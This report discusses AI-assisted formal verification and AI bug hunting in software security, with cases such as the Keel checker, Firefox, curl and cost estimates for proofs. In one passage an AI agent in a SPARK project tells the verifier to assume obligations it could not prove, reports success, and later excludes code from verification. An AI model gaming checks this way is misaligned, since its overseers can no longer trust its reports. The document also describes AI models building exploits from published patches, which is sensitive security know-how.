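The research system BCF lets the user submit a proof that such a program is safe. A checker inside the kernel, about 5,000 lines of C, examines the proof. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 errors in this checker while describing it formally (*Keel*, 2026). Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, and some code accessed memory out of bounds. An attacker could use a forged proof to get the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

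Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs and makes no memory errors. They compared the two checkers on the same inputs, including 64 million generated proofs. Keel rejected the forged proofs that BCF's checker accepted. In a separate set of 1,891 proofs, it still accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast.

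The two checkers did the same job on the same inputs, so this is better evidence than the lean-zip experiment. But Cai and colleagues already knew about the old checker's errors when they designed Keel, and a careful rewrite without proofs might also have avoided many of them. Keel's guarantee also depends on the C compiler and on the part of the kernel that works out what the user has to prove.

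### Bugs found by trying to prove their absence

OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing all 123 libraries when Anthropic and Theorem turned the fuzzing harnesses into theorems and set out to prove them. The fuzzers and the prover were therefore both checking whether any input could crash the program. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

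A proof attempt can expose such errors because it must cover every path. For the 64-byte buffer, the proof gets stuck where it needs n to be at most 64, even if no fuzzer has tried a larger n. The project penalised Claude for each repair, so it had little incentive to report bugs that weren't there. But the theorems also require the code to be free of endless loops and failed assertions, so many of the errors may be of no use to an attacker.

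These results compare AI proof writing with fuzzing, not with AI bug hunting. Claude reads the code closely when it writes a proof, and it might have found the same bugs by reading alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source libraries without proving anything.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) applied a similar method to the standard Python interpreter. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Agents proved theorems about each copy only after this testing, and another agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports.

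Many of the bugs were in cases that Python's manual barely covers, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. Writing a proof requires specifying what happens in such cases, which a programmer can otherwise overlook. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Triggering them takes Python code, so they matter for security mainly in services that run code written by strangers.

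Even a very small effort of this kind can be useful. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

DeepMind ran the test in reverse by putting two old bugs back into Signal's code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system proved the code insecure in both cases. A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. The two proofs show that the specifications are strong enough to exclude these bugs. But a system that caught only half of all such bugs would still have a 25% chance of catching both, and the models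 may have seen the published fixes during training.

The order of the searches also matters. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) notes that the number of bugs a search finds depends as much on the program's reliability, which reflects any earlier fuzzing, as on the quality of the search. On code that fuzzers have already searched, a prover can find only the bugs they missed. The hundreds of bugs in the 123 libraries therefore show that fuzzing had missed a lot, but not how many bugs each method would have found on code that neither had searched.

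### One model with and without a specification

Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, tested whether a formal specification helps a model find bugs. Monad accepts transactions before it executes them, based on account balances from three blocks earlier. By the time it executes a transaction, the sender may have spent the money for the fee. Monad therefore reserves 10 MON, its currency, in each account, with a few exceptions. The property to prove is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay the fee.

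Category Labs proved this for a model of the design in 2025, but the C++ code that checked the reserve still had a bug. Monad saves time by executing transactions in parallel on provisional balances, and repeats a transaction only if a balance has changed in a way that matters. Suppose an account provisionally holds 15 MON and a transaction spends 4. That leaves 11, so the reserve check passes. But an earlier transaction turns out to have reduced the balance to 12. The account can still afford to spend 4, so Monad doesn't repeat the transaction, and the balance drops to 8, which is below the reserve. The bug crashed one machine on a test network before the public launch.

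In June 2026, Category Labs gave this code to Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways:

- **Code and written design:** the model missed the bug in repeated trials, and the one error it did report in the C++ code wasn't real.
- **Formal specification, with a request to sketch a proof:** the model missed the bug and sketched an invalid proof.
- **Formal specification, with a request for a counterexample:** the model found the bug.

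The specification alone wasn't enough, since the model had it when it sketched the invalid proof. The model found a violation only when asked to look for one. None of the three trials asked for a counterexample without the formal specification, so they can't separate the effect of the specification from that of the request.

A specification can be useful before anyone proves it. Category Labs found that agents often take days to write a proof, and sometimes spend days trying to prove something false. The same agents often find a counterexample immediately when explicitly asked for one.

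Another bug was in a design that let users change the size of their reserve. A change took effect only after a delay, and for a few blocks after an increase, Monad could accept transactions that would be unable to pay. Category Labs tried several models on the design document:

| 2026 | Model | Task | Found the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | Prove a design of its own, then look for a counterexample to the document | Yes |
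| March | GPT-5.4 | Review only | Yes |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Review only | No |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a proof | Yes |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review only | No |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review with an old proof of another design | Yes |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review only | Yes |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the bug only with a proof, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it without one. Proofs may therefore become less necessary for finding a given bug as models improve. Category Labs warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions and that its earlier proofs may have been in the newer models' training data.

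Opus 4.8 also missed a bug that looks simpler. An early version of the design checked the reserve only in the sender's account, but under certain conditions a transaction sent by Bob could empty Alice's account. The model found a different and perhaps subtler bug in the same document. It also missed an error in Monad's C++ storage code that a proof had exposed. But the company's own formal work first revealed three of these four bugs, so this selection of bugs favours proofs.

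Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. The simplest methods worked best, which is a reason for caution about elaborate ones.

### Defects that survived the proofs

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) lists the defects that came up in his own project after every proof had succeeded. AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification, and SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

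One defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. It passed the official tests for the smallest version, so the mistake showed up only in the tests for the larger versions.

Another was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The standard derives each session key by joining four values and hashing them, and the agent swapped two of the four:

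- **Standard:** HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- **Agent:** HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, doesn't use these keys, so it worked, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had written the software at both ends, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed. Philipp therefore warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both a program and its tests.

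No theorem was false in either case. For FrodoKEM and SSH, the verifier had shown only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and nobody had specified the correct result. Fuzzers that look for crashes wouldn't have found these defects either, because neither defect causes a crash. The proofs also couldn't show whether the running time reveals a secret key, so Philipp used measuring tools to check this and made the result a pass-or-fail test for the agent.

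More worryingly, when the agent failed to prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp found this in a review and banned it. The agent then began to exclude pieces of code from verification altogether. Philipp couldn't ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proofs, so people still had to check what the agent had left out. An attacker with access to such a program might find ordinary flaws in code that its owner believes is proved.

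### The missing experiment

In these cases, testers never broke a checked theorem whose assumptions held. They found flaws in code without proofs, flaws in a runtime or processor model that the proofs assumed was correct, and violations of properties that nobody had stated. This is good evidence that proved code has the property in its theorem, and equally good evidence that whatever the proof assumes or leaves out needs testing. It doesn't show whether a defender should spend a given sum on proofs or on bug hunting, because nobody has given an attacker and a prover equal budgets on the same programs.

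Such an experiment could use the OSS-Fuzz libraries, whose harnesses already define the same question for both sides. Some should be heavily tested and others hardly at all, so that earlier searches don't decide the result. It could run as follows:

1. The researchers plant known flaws in each library, as DARPA did, and make three copies.
2. They leave one copy as it is. On another, an AI model hunts for flaws and repairs them. On the last, the same model repairs flaws and tries to complete a proof, with the same number of tokens and hours of human help.
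3. A separate model with an equal budget attacks all three copies, at first only through the harness.
4. It then attacks them in any way it likes, including through the runtime, the compiler and functions that the harness never calls.

Comparing the searched copy with the proved copy would show what a proof adds to an AI's close reading of the code. Attacks through the harness would test the theorem, and unrestricted attacks would test what it leaves out. That could be a lot, since each proof covers only the calls that its harness makes, as Lim and colleagues point out. Copies with unfinished proofs would have to stay in the comparison, because a defender spends resources on failed proof attempts too.

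The experiment would need many libraries. If the attacker fails against all n proved copies, then with 95% confidence the share of such programs that it could break is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 libraries this limit is 9.5%, and for all 123 it is 2.4%. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with several budgets, because the winner may depend on the budget. With a small budget, the prover might run out of tokens halfway through the proof and leave flaws that a bug hunter would have repaired. With a larger one, it could finish the proof and leave the attacker only the edges of the verified code to target.

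## Could finding and fixing every bug do the job without proofs?

Defenders would have much less need for proofs if they could use AI to find and fix every flaw in a program. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that this is becoming possible. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before defenders know about it.) Mozilla reasons that Firefox has a finite number of defects, and that AI can now find the ones that only experts used to find.

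### Mozilla's claim and the Firefox numbers

Mozilla had long considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so it tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Fuzzing was cheap but covered some parts of the browser poorly. Experts who read the code found flaws that fuzzing missed, but they were few and worked slowly. An attacker could have an expert spend months looking for one flaw, but Mozilla couldn't afford to have experts search the whole browser. If a model can find whatever an expert can, Mozilla can afford to search the whole browser.

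The argument also requires that experts or models can find every important flaw. Mozilla gives two reasons to believe they can. People designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and an elite researcher could have found every flaw the models found. The second reason is weak because the flaws the models found don't show whether there are others that neither models nor experts can find.

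Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 423 include those 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and another 111 that Mozilla found itself, about two thirds of them with AI models. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

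Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. A high rating doesn't show that a bug would let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla assumes that any memory error of this kind might be exploitable, without building exploits to check, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of the browser's sandbox.

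In May, Mozilla said it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and the fixes in later releases are consistent with that. Firefox 154, released on 18 August, fixed 54 individually listed flaws, 16 of them high-severity, and four groups of bugs that Mozilla had found internally (Mozilla, 2026). Firefox 159 followed in late October with 167 security fixes, dozens of them for flaws found with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November, OpenAI said its security model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these 81 may be among the 167 fixed in Firefox 159.

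The rise from 54 to 167 doesn't show that Firefox got worse, because by October Mozilla had stopped grouping the memory errors it found internally and was publishing a separate advisory for each (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer, in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), also warn against using the number of published vulnerabilities to measure security, because companies don't have to publish the ones they find themselves. Even so, one release six months after the big search contained several times as many security fixes as a typical month of 2025.

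### How to estimate what is left

The number of flaws a search finds doesn't show how many are left. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The same method works with two searches of one program. Suppose the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws turn up in both. The second search has then found a share m/n₁ of the flaws from the first. If it found the same share of all N flaws in the program, n₂/N = m/n₁, and therefore

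N = n₁ · n₂ / m

If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 different flaws, so about ten should remain.

This estimate is only right if the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Each team finds 80% of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, so each finds 40, and on average they share 32. The formula gives

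40 × 40 / 32 = 50

The teams have found 48 different flaws and conclude that two remain, when 52 do. Two searches with the same AI model are likely to lead to this mistake, because the same flaws are easy for both to find. Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that curl gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. Those duplicates are weak evidence that curl is running out of flaws.

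The estimate can instead be too high if the teams concentrate on different parts of the program and so find few of the same flaws. The formula also assumes that nobody adds flaws between the searches.

### Do the flaws run out?

Researchers disagreed about this long before AI could find flaws. In 2005, Eric Rescorla asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether finding and patching flaws made software measurably better. He examined the dates of flaw reports for several operating systems and found no clear sign that reports became rarer as a version aged. If a program has so many flaws that fixing some makes little difference, an attacker will rarely find the same ones as the defender. A fix then prevents few attacks, while publishing it tells attackers about a flaw they might never have found.

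Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2006 in *Milk or Wine*, a study of 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They separated old code from new, because flaws in new code can hide a decline in the old ones. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became rarer, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these flaws.

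OpenBSD also shows that flaws can remain after such a decline in reports. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there that had been in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Reports became rarer because people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, and a better method later found more.

AI weakens Rescorla's argument if it leads attackers and defenders to find the same flaws more often, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might. In November, an AI search produced a long list of claimed vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg thought others would probably have found them anyway.

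### Why an empty list didn't mean curl was finished

Few programs are better suited to testing Mozilla's claim than curl, because so many tools have searched it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he estimates that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes by May 2026, and says new bugs were slowly getting harder to find. He didn't think the end was near. The following months proved him right:

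| 2026 | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | One confirmed vulnerability |
| June | Many researchers, including AISLE | 18 vulnerabilities published with one release, a record |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing new |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, leading to six published vulnerabilities |
| October | Many researchers | About ten reports a day for a week or so, 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication |
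| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities |

The August result comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE sells the system that found the six flaws, so it has a reason to advertise the comparison. But Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before AISLE's search, and in *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) he credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has found in curl. When two searches both find nothing, the capture-recapture formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, so it can't be used to estimate how many flaws remain.

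Researchers kept finding bugs in curl partly because more of them were looking. AISLE (2026) attributes June's record partly to Stenberg's own post about Mythos, which prompted many researchers to examine curl.

The flaws found in curl also seem to be getting less serious. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that Anthropic's service rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity and one as medium. He calls the severity trivial and may reconsider taking part. Curl may therefore be running out of dangerous flaws while minor ones keep turning up. That would be a success for bug hunting, but counting reports can't confirm it, because one serious flaw could remain among hundreds of harmless ones.

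### From a reported flaw to a repaired machine

Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone repairs it. Help Net Security gives figures from Anthropic's public count for 22 May 2026, and Anthropic updated the count on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

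The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Many of the reports were recent, which makes the 12% look worse than it is. A fairer test is the 1,596 flaws that maintainers already knew about in May. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, which is very unlikely, only 39% had a known patch more than five months later. Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

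Someone has to triage each finding by checking whether it is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already reported it. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers after the firms' review. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. When Anthropic skips the outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, the maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

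Stenberg says that maintainers need hours to days to assess a report, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Ten reports a day at four hours each would keep five people busy full time. Better-written reports take longer to assess because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. These reports are often technically correct but wrong about whether a bug is a security problem. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in curl were limitations already described in curl's documentation.

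Mozilla could fix 423 bugs in a month because more than 100 people contributed code. Most open-source projects have far fewer contributors. Larger organisations also struggle. In a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said the biggest obstacle to securing their software supply chain was finding more flaws than they could fix.

In response, the curl team will handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that anyone can help assess them and propose fixes, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. More serious reports will stay private.

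A fix in the source code doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Curl's maintainers learned on 6 May of the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and they planned to disclose the flaw with the late June release, about seven weeks later.

**Installation.** Stenberg estimates that curl has more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Most owners of these devices have never heard of curl and depend on the manufacturer to include the fixed version in an update.

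Anthropic's count of patched flaws is a lower bound on the number that maintainers have fixed, because it leaves out finished fixes that haven't been released and released ones that Anthropic hasn't noticed. It doesn't count installations, so it isn't a lower bound on the number of protected machines.

### How good are AI-written patches?

AI could do some of this work by writing the repairs. In May, Stenberg found that AI tools could often suggest a patch, but the patch was usually incomplete. The systems in DARPA's 2025 final also patched fewer of the planted flaws than they found. Newer models are probably better. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes for the 81 Firefox flaws, and many of the OSS Scanner's reports on curl came with patches.

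A person still has to decide whether a patch is right. In October, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving far more changes written partly by AI, that their quality varied, and that some contributors didn't seem to understand what they had submitted. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

An incomplete patch can easily pass its tests. Suppose a model fixes the 64-byte buffer overflow by rejecting every message with n greater than 64. This blocks the input that caused the original crash, n = 70. But if the program stores n as a number that can be negative, an attacker can send n = −1, which passes the check. C's standard copying function then treats −1 as a huge positive number and writes far past the end of the buffer. A test that repeats the original attack would miss this, but a proof of memory safety would fail until the code handled negative values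 of n.

### When the repair helps the attacker

Rescorla's worry that a published fix reveals the flaw has become more serious. Open-source projects usually publish a fix in their code before users receive it in an update. During this "patch gap", attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and attack anyone who still has the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. The researchers gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and it built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

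Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. They spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would fail too.

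Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a project publishes a fix just after one weekly update and ships it in the next, an attacker who needs two days to write an exploit has five days left to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing them separately if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping source code secret helps less than it used to, since Mythos can work out flaws from Windows updates without the source code, as Anthropic has shown.

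The patch gap is also a problem whenever a proof attempt exposes a bug in a program that people already use. Each of the hundreds of repairs Claude made while proving the OSS-Fuzz libraries could have shown an attacker where a bug was.

### Where bug hunting and proofs need each other

Bug hunting has the great advantage of working on the software people use today. Mozilla couldn't stop to rewrite decades of C++ code, let alone write a specification for a whole browser and prove that the code meets it, but it could fix hundreds of flaws within weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that bug hunting of this kind favours defenders, provided they can write the patches and get them to users quickly. So far many seem unable to, judging by the number of reported flaws without patches.

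Defenders who rely on finding and fixing bugs never know when to stop. Each better model is a reason to search all the old code again. Mythos 5.2, for example, found about twice as many flaws in Firefox as its predecessor. Programmers also keep adding code, and Mozilla plans to have AI check every change as it arrives. Defenders who use proofs also have to update them when the code changes, but not when attackers get a better model.

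It therefore makes sense to hunt for bugs first in code that nobody will prove correct soon, and to use proofs where one mistake would expose everything else. Hunting for bugs is also the best way to test the assumptions behind a proof, as the flaw in Lean's runtime showed. Defenders can also learn from a series of similar bugs which kind of flaw to rule out altogether.

Mozilla blocked a class of attacks on Firefox without proofs. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla stopped blocking these attacks one at a time and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. When it later searched Firefox with AI, the logs contained many failed attempts by the models to escape this way.

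A proof could also rule out gaps in the checks that a sandbox relies on. Firefox runs some outside libraries in a sandbox called RLBox, which checks values before the rest of the browser uses them. An AI search found a gap in these checks that let an attacker escape the sandbox. Mozilla fixed it, but only a proof that no unchecked value can get through would rule out another. Specifying the checking code is a much smaller task than specifying a browser.

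## How much software could be proved correct, and at what price?

Specifying a whole browser would be hard, and proving that its code meets the specification would be even harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort needed to prove a program correct grows with the square of its length, so a program twice as long takes four times as much work. If that is right, even very fast AI could prove only fairly small programs correct.

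### The square law

The estimate is based on limited data from earlier proofs, mainly seL4's. Effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, and the length of the specification grew roughly in proportion to the length of the code. But the length of the proof grew with the square of the length of the specification.

The essay doesn't explain the square, but invariants are a likely reason. Most of the seL4 proof showed that the kernel's functions preserve its invariants. If 100 functions each have to preserve 50 invariants, that takes 5,000 arguments. A kernel with twice as many of both needs 20,000.

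Take seL4 as the reference, with 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, and suppose AI makes the work s times faster. Proving n lines then takes this many person-years:

20 · (n / 10,000)² / s

As an upper limit on what anyone might spend, the essay uses 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that went into the Linux kernel. Setting the formula equal to 7,500 and solving for n gives

n = 10,000 · √(375 · s)

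That is about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 if s is 10, and 1.9 million if s is 100. The essay gives more cautious round numbers of 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Because of the square root, AI has to become 100 times faster before defenders can prove correct a program ten times as long with the same resources.

The essay names several widely used programs that might be small enough to prove. One is Firecracker, which keeps the customers of Amazon's cloud apart. The formula gives these efforts in person-years:

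| Program | Lines of code | Without AI | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 | 44 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 49 |
| Linux today | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Proving Linux correct within 7,500 person-years would take a speed-up of about 43,000 times. According to the essay, a speed-up of three to ten times is most plausible over the next few years. The essay also cautions that its estimates of effort come from a single project and exclude writing the specification.

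### How much faster has AI made proofs?

Some projects have already reached or passed the essay's range. According to a presentation by the Lean proof assistant project (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days with Claude. He would have expected the work to take five to six months without it, which implies a speed-up, s, of between four and five. Dalal's figures for Succinct's cryptographic protocol imply a speed-up of five to ten.

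For xv6, the formula predicts 8.9 person-years without AI. Two researchers working full time for 102 days would have spent about 0.6 person-years, which makes s about 16. This comparison is rough, because the xv6 theorems differ from seL4's and the researchers may have had other work to do.

Much larger speed-ups have been reported for tasks that left people little to decide. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes AI agents that translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proofs from Rocq to Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. People spent about two days on it, not counting the time it took to build the system. Doing the work by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as long.

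Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, arrives at an even larger ratio for a 166-page mathematics paper by OpenAI. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long:

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours, so the ratio is about 7,800. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are computer time rather than human working time. Even with s = 7,800, the square law would limit defenders to proving about 17 million lines correct, less than half of Linux.

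The law seems to overestimate the work for zlib, predicting about 60 person-years if s is 10. In October 2026, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the standard for its format. Anthropic hasn't said how much work this took, but the announcement has 15 authors. If all of them had worked for a full year, this proof and the proofs about 123 libraries would have taken 15 person-years in total. The comparison is inexact, though, because the kernel's version is shorter than the full library.

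### Ways around the square

If somebody can divide a program into m equal parts and prove each one separately, the square law gives a total effort of

m · 20 · (n / (m · 10,000))² / s

which is one m-th of the effort for the undivided program. Linux would make 4,000 parts of 10,000 lines. At 20 person-years each, they would take 80,000 person-years without AI and 5,000 with the speed-up of 16 estimated for xv6. That is less than the 7,500 person-years that seemed hopelessly small before.

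This calculation assumes that the parts are independent. But someone must specify what each part guarantees to the others, and each proof relies on those guarantees. If every part of a kernel can change the same data, the guarantees may become almost as complicated as the code. In xv6, the agents were worst at deciding which part should control which data.

A program that divides well into parts can take far less work to prove correct. In Theorem Labs' textbook, more than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency made success about three times rarer, and no attempt with more than nine succeeded. The developers instead gave the model the finished translations of earlier statements, so it had to translate only one new statement at a time. With this method, the agents got through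 97% of the textbook without help. But the textbook's material was already in a sensible order, which is true of few old programs.

OSS-Verify avoided the square law by never attempting a large program. Its 239 theorems are about separate programs, and the example that OpenNET gives has about 18,000 instructions. If effort grows with the square of size, proving one program as long as all 239 together would take 239 times as much work as the separate proofs. The separate proofs take less work because they prove less, since they don't show that the libraries work safely together in one program.

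Leip distinguishes one-time costs, such as modeling the processor, from costs that recur with each program, such as writing the statement to prove. A reusable lemma about a C library function is also a one-time cost, because it has to be proved only once for all the programs that call the function. However, *please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such investments to a constant factor. Even if they halve the cost of every proof, a program twice as long still costs four times as much. The post asks developers of AI provers to publish how their costs grow, since defenders need to know whether they can afford a proof before an attacker breaks the program.

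The law's premise is weaker for narrow properties. For full correctness, a longer program needs a longer specification, and the square in the law comes from the specification's length. But a narrow property such as "this program never crashes" is as short to state for a million lines of code as for a hundred. The proof still gets longer, because it has to cover more code and needs more invariants, but the seL4 data don't show how quickly it grows.

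Even line counts are misleading when compared across projects. If proof length grows with the square of program length, a smaller program should need fewer lines of proof per line of code. xv6 is smaller than seL4, but it has about eight times as many lines of proof per line of code. Its proof is about machine code, and the AI agents that wrote it had no reason to keep it short. CompCert's proofs are only eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

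A fair test would need one model, one property and one set of tools applied to programs of different sizes. If a program with n₁ lines takes E₁ tokens to prove and one with n₂ lines takes E₂, the exponent is

log(E₂ / E₁) / log(n₂ / n₁)

An exponent of 1 would mean that effort grows in proportion to size, and an exponent of 2 would confirm the square law. If doubling the size tripled the tokens, the exponent would be about 1.6. No published data allow this calculation for whole programs. Theorem Labs found that length was the best predictor of how much computation a textbook statement needed, and that computation rose sharply from 17 lines, but this pattern may not hold for programs of 17,000 lines.

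The exponent relating proof effort to program size matters more than any likely speed-up. Theorem Labs calculates a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year across well-known projects, including seL4 and CompCert. If that rate applied to programs of any size, 40 million lines would take about 16,000 person-years without AI, instead of 320 million.

### From lines of proof to dollars

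In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to transform the economics of verification because a model's mistakes don't matter much when the checker rejects every invalid proof. The model can try again, so the price of a proof is largely the price of all the attempts, including the failed ones.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, lists the prices of the model that did so well on VeriContest. They depend on what the model does with the tokens:

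| Use | Price per million tokens | Price of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading stored text | $0.20 | $20 |
| Reading new text | $4 | $400 |
| Storing text for later | $5 | $500 |
| Writing | $20 | $2,000 |

A token count alone is therefore a poor guide to the price. An agent working on a long proof repeatedly rereads the same files. If 90 million of its 100 million tokens were rereading, 5 million were reading new text and 5 million were writing, it would cost $18 for the rereading, $20 for the new text and $100 for the writing, or $138 in total.

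Two other projects allow a rough estimate for the OSS-Verify proof with 600,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 13 million lines of Lean, for which the agents wrote about six billion tokens. That is about 460 tokens per finished line, including failed attempts. At the same rate, 600,000 lines would take about 276 million tokens of writing:

600,000 × 460 × $20 / 1,000,000 ≈ $5,500

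The xv6 project suggests a lower price. Its AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000 for 1.27 million lines, or about $2.40 per thousand lines, which gives about $1,400 for 600,000. The $1,400 is probably too low for a company that works at scale, because subscriptions usually cost less than paying for each token. The $5,500 estimate could be too low because it leaves out the cost of everything the model read, or too high because proofs about machine code may be far more repetitive than proofs about number theory.

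At the same two rates, all 180 million lines would cost about $430,000 and $1.7 million. Keles puts the project's output at a billion lines, which would cost more than five times as much.

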